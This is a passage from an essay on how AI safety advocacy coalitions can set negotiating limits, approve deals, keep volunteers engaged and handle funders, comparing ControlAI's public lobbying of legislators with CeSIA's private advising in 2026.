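A coalition can agree on what its side could concede, and put that in writing, before negotiations begin. In 1997, health groups were still arguing about what their side could concede to the tobacco companies after negotiators had announced a deal.

Before the lobbyists for the DNA licence meet the manufacturers, for example, the member groups could agree to let them trade away the licence fee and the length of the licence freely. The lobbyists would have to check with the groups before accepting an exemption for universities, and they could not accept a ceiling on state laws at all. Volunteers would then know in advance what they might lose, and the lobbyists would still have something to offer.

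Bargaining theory suggests that limits on what a lobbyist can concede can also improve the offer. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who visibly cannot concede sometimes does better than one who can. Suppose the manufacturers would prefer any licence of at least three years to no law, and the campaign would prefer any licence of up to eight. A lobbyist free to accept any length in that range might settle on six. If the member groups have publicly ruled out anything over four, the manufacturers have to accept three or four years or go without a deal.

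But if the manufacturers will not go below five, the same limit blocks a bill that both sides would have preferred to no bill. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this trade-off in 1988 for governments that negotiate abroad and need approval at home. A government whose legislature will accept less has a stronger bargaining position, but its talks are more likely to fail.

There is less evidence from actual coalitions, but it suggests that writing a limit down is not enough. In 2004 the board of the Human Rights Campaign, the largest American gay rights group, resolved to support a federal ban on job discrimination only if it protected transgender people. Three years later the bill's sponsor removed that protection because he lacked the votes. The group declined to oppose the narrower bill and eventually urged the House to pass it, while more than 300 other organisations campaigned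 against it. The House passed the bill, but it never became law because the Senate did not take it up. By supporting it, the Human Rights Campaign had lost the trust of many allies.

Limits can also go out of date. One that names a particular amount of computing power may be pointless in two years, so coalitions are safer writing down what the rule has to achieve and setting a date for revising it. Limits can also leak, and a company that learns the worst terms a coalition will accept has no reason to offer better ones. Practitioners usually advise publishing the absolute refusals and keeping the rest private, but this advice rests on their own judgement, and it means asking volunteers to trust a document they have not read.

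### Letting member groups approve the deal

No list of limits can cover every clause, so somebody still has to decide whether the finished bill is good enough. If the lobbyists decide alone, the organisers may refuse to defend it.

Under an approval rule, the lobbyist tells committee staff from the start that she can recommend a text but cannot accept it. The member groups choose delegates in advance and settle how large a majority they need. They must also promise a quick answer, perhaps within 48 hours, because Congress often produces the final text of a bill at the last minute.

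Unions have the most experience of letting members vote on a deal. In September 2024 the leaders of the machinists' union at Boeing recommended a contract that would raise pay by 25 per cent over four years, and about 95 per cent of voting members rejected it. The members went on strike for seven weeks, turned down a second offer, and then accepted a raise of 38 per cent. Their leaders had underestimated what the company would pay. A coalition that votes down a bill usually has less leverage, because it can withhold only its support, while the machinists could stop Boeing from building aircraft.

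Votes also take time and make secrets harder to keep. A vote among organisations may not reflect what their members think, since a group with a million names on a mailing list and one with forty active volunteers may each have one vote. If every group has a veto, the one with the least to gain can block the bill. A two-thirds rule prevents that, but groups that lose the vote may still campaign against the bill. The health reform network held together after it lost its public insurance plan, but its leading members had each committed staff and money, which probably did more to keep them in the network than any voting rule would have.

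### Terms that leave room for another campaign

Even a deal that everyone approves can end a movement if it leaves members with nothing to do next. To prevent this, lobbyists can ask for a federal law that sets only a minimum standard, so that volunteers can keep winning stricter laws in their own states. They can also ask for a required review, which gives volunteers a date by which officials must reconsider the rule.

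The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, a law on pesticide residues in food, included a version of this bargain. The food industry wanted uniform national limits, and Congress barred states from setting stricter ones. But for each residue, the bar applied only after the EPA found that the federal limit met a new, tougher safety standard. Vermont's campaigners for food labels did not get a similar condition.

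The law also gave the EPA ten years to re-examine every existing limit, and environmental groups sued when they thought the agency was falling behind. By August 2006 the EPA had reviewed 9,637 of 9,721 limits. It recommended revoking about 3,200 of them and changing another 1,200.

The Clean Air Act similarly requires the EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years. When the agency missed the deadline for soot, the American Lung Association sued, and in 1997 the EPA set its first limits on the finest particles. These cases are good evidence that a review can produce stricter rules when someone can enforce the deadline in court. However, lawyers did most of the enforcing, so a review will keep volunteers engaged with an issue only if organisers give them a part in it.

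Expiry dates have a worse record. The 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapsed because no movement was strong enough to get it renewed. An expiry date seems more useful on a concession the campaign made, such as preemption, which stops states from passing their own laws, but Congress can extend concessions too. In October 2001 it gave the government new surveillance powers and set sixteen of the provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date on preemption is still better than none, provided the safeguards do not lapse on the same day, as they would have under the June 2026 AI draft.

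It helps most if the restriction continues when nobody acts. California's 1976 halt on new nuclear plants works this way, so supporters of nuclear power have had to do the campaigning.

Companies will concede less for a national law that Congress has to reopen in three years, because they want one partly so that they can stop arguing. They can also ask for weaker rules when the law is reviewed, so a review favours whichever side is better organised at the time.

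### Keeping members after the law passes

In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han distinguished between mobilising people and organising them. A mobiliser tries to get as many people as possible to do something once, such as sign a petition, and makes it as easy as she can. An organiser tries to make people better at leading. She puts a volunteer in charge of something that matters, gives him a team that depends on him, and discusses with him afterwards what went wrong.

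Han studied local chapters of two national organisations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors, and compared chapters that had many active members with chapters in similar places that had few. The low-engagement chapters often relied on a few dedicated people, whom Han calls lone wolves, to do nearly all the work, or they concentrated on getting large numbers of people to do small things. The high-engagement chapters also sent out mass appeals, but they treated the people who responded as possible leaders and gave them real responsibility. Han concluded that engagement depended heavily on how chapters treated their volunteers, not just on whom they attracted.

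She could not assign these methods to chapters at random. A chapter with keen members can share out its work more easily, so the members' keenness may be partly a cause of these methods as well as a result. She also measured participation, not whether the chapters changed any laws.

*Prisms of the People* (2021), a later book by Han, Elizabeth McKenna and Michelle Oyakawa, deals more directly with the conflict between lobbyists and volunteers. It covers six organisations that had become unusually powerful for their resources. Their members were committed to one another as well as to particular demands, so leaders could change course in a negotiation without losing them. Because the researchers chose groups that had succeeded, the book does not show how many others worked in the same way and failed.

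Once a law passes, volunteers need new work, and enforcement can provide some. A 1992 federal law required states to inspect shops for cigarette sales to minors, and the inspectors work with teenagers who try to buy a packet under adult supervision. The share of shops that sold to the teenagers fell from about 40 per cent in 1997 to less than 10 per cent by 2011. Other measures against smoking probably helped, but the inspections gave young people a useful role for years after the law passed.

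Frontier AI is harder to check this way because volunteers can't inspect unreleased models. Trained members could compare the safety policies that California requires companies to publish with what the companies later disclose about incidents, but this work would occupy dozens of people rather than thousands.

Organising is also slow. Coaching thirty local leaders can take a year, while writing an email to a hundred thousand people takes an afternoon. A campaign that faces a vote in three weeks has to mobilise the supporters it already has.

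### What funders can change

Someone has to pay the coach during that year, but funders often prefer results they can count. Each group also has a reason to claim a shared victory as its own, because allies who worked on a bill together may compete for the same grant a few months later, and a group that admits it played a small part could lose.

Leicht, who wants AI safety donors to back several rival strategies, thinks this kind of competition tends to favour groups that are already large. Their lobbyists and track record attract more donations, which improve their record further. When Anthropic looked for a group to fund, he writes, few were run by experienced political staff. He would rather see safety groups fight one another in Congress than unite around ideas that none of them is very confident in.

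Leicht argues against concentrating the money because political spending soon loses its effect. Once a few politicians have a message that suits their voters and a reason to stick to it, further spending goes into elections that it seldom decides. He also describes the opposing case, which is that Democrats will lead on regulating technology and none of them can win against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion, so funders should join that coalition or spend their money on something else. He accepts that funding many groups means giving up control, because experienced operatives may take a donor's advice on policy but not on tactics.

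This is a practitioner's argument, but historical research supports part of it. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis found that the NAACP wanted to concentrate on lynching and mob violence in the 1920s, until the Garland Fund, a foundation whose money it needed, steered it towards education. That work eventually led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools. A funder can therefore help win a major victory while taking the choice of goal away from the people doing the work.

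A donor that backs several strategies risks funding both sides of a dispute. A foundation that supports both a pause campaign and a group negotiating over audits could ask them to warn each other before they endorse or attack a bill. It could also pay their running costs for several years, so that neither needs quick publicity to keep its funding. Both ideas are sensible, but nobody has tested whether they reduce conflict between the groups.

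### ControlAI and the quieter advisers

ControlAI, a nonprofit that began its parliamentary work in Britain, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. This is the kind of demand an outside movement would make, but ControlAI pursues it by lobbying. Under its Direct Institutional Plan, staff meet legislators one at a time, tell them plainly that AI could wipe out humanity, and ask for their public support.

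ControlAI began its parliamentary outreach in December 2024 with about three people and no contacts in Parliament. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that 125 British legislators, 93 of them at Westminster, had signed its statement by May 2026. About half of those it briefed signed. The climate campaign Zero Hour took about five and a half years to win the support of 246. The paper acknowledges a conflict of interest, since both authors belong to a community that works with ControlAI. It also estimates that more than 10,000 emails from constituents produced only five to ten of the signatures, so the meetings deserve most of the credit.

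The method seems to work outside Britain too. In Canada, a single ControlAI employee has briefed more than 135 legislators since July 2025, and over 40 now publicly support its statement there, according to Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*

In February 2026 the plan's originator harshly criticized other groups. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* accuses them of spending a decade finding clever reasons not to mention extinction, and complains that donors kept suggesting "less problematic" projects. One reader objected that only about 35 of the 650 MPs were among the 112 signatories at the time, and that 33 MPs had just signed a motion about chatbots. He looked up five of the MPs and found only one, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, talking about superintelligence. Another reader replied that the essay was about whether politicians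 would listen at all, and that experts had said they would not.

Charbel-Raphael (2026), a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, argues for quieter work in *The invisible side of AI governance*. He estimates that 70 per cent of CeSIA's work is private, mostly memos and letters to a single policymaker. He calls arriving with a prepared warning "the bazooka". He thinks it can work on a parliament with hundreds of members but is risky in a government where three or four officials matter and all know one another. CeSIA first tries to be useful on whatever an official is working on, and waits until the official asks for its opinion.

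He gives the example of a UNESCO working group that had drafted a report on red lines for AI. The draft covered what people should not do with AI but not what AI systems themselves should never do. CeSIA wrote the missing section, and the group included it. He also thinks that campaigners for a moratorium on AI development neglect less demanding requests that governments might grant, such as mandatory incident reporting.

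A reader who works in French AI policy doubted that CeSIA had caused the results for which it claimed partial credit. He added that mistakes in private advice go uncorrected because nobody outside can criticise a bad memo. He also said that one clumsy adviser can lead an office to turn away every other group without their knowing why, and that advisers who want to stay trusted have a reason to avoid raising anything unwelcome. Charbel-Raphael edited the post to clarify that CeSIA had not taken part in most of the decisions he listed. He had already partly accepted a colleague's point that public pressure may have made those decisions possible.

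He also took seriously an objection from Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI. CeSIA counts how often official documents adopt its recommendations, but officials tend to adopt what they already find acceptable, so a high count may mean that CeSIA has adjusted to them. ControlAI's signatures have a different weakness, since a legislator can sign a statement and do nothing more.

Each side believes that funders are biased against it. ControlAI complains that they prefer respectable projects, while CeSIA co-founder Charbel-Raphael complains that they prefer visible ones. Both may be right about different donors. They disagree less about advocacy itself. In a companion essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphael argues that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research. He thinks ControlAI's plan makes sense in Britain, where prime ministers come from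 Parliament, but less sense in France, where the president's office and a few ministries decide AI policy.

A message that works on legislators may not recruit volunteers. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Social Change Lab trial from March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about human extinction did the least to make them willing to act. Separate groups therefore have a reason to use different messages, as long as neither has to deny what the other says.

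Events since the summer have strengthened ControlAI's case. In September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports its campaign, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back it, and ControlAI published the letter (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Two months later Ben Lake, the one MP the sceptical reader had found speaking on the subject, secured the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

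But the government opposes Sobel's bill. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop such systems in Britain, but a lawyer told Breese that this was an overstatement. ControlAI has had little chance to correct him in person. By lgonza's count, ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. A group with CeSIA's methods might get a meeting more easily, and could tell the minister that 70 of his colleagues had already asked for a law.
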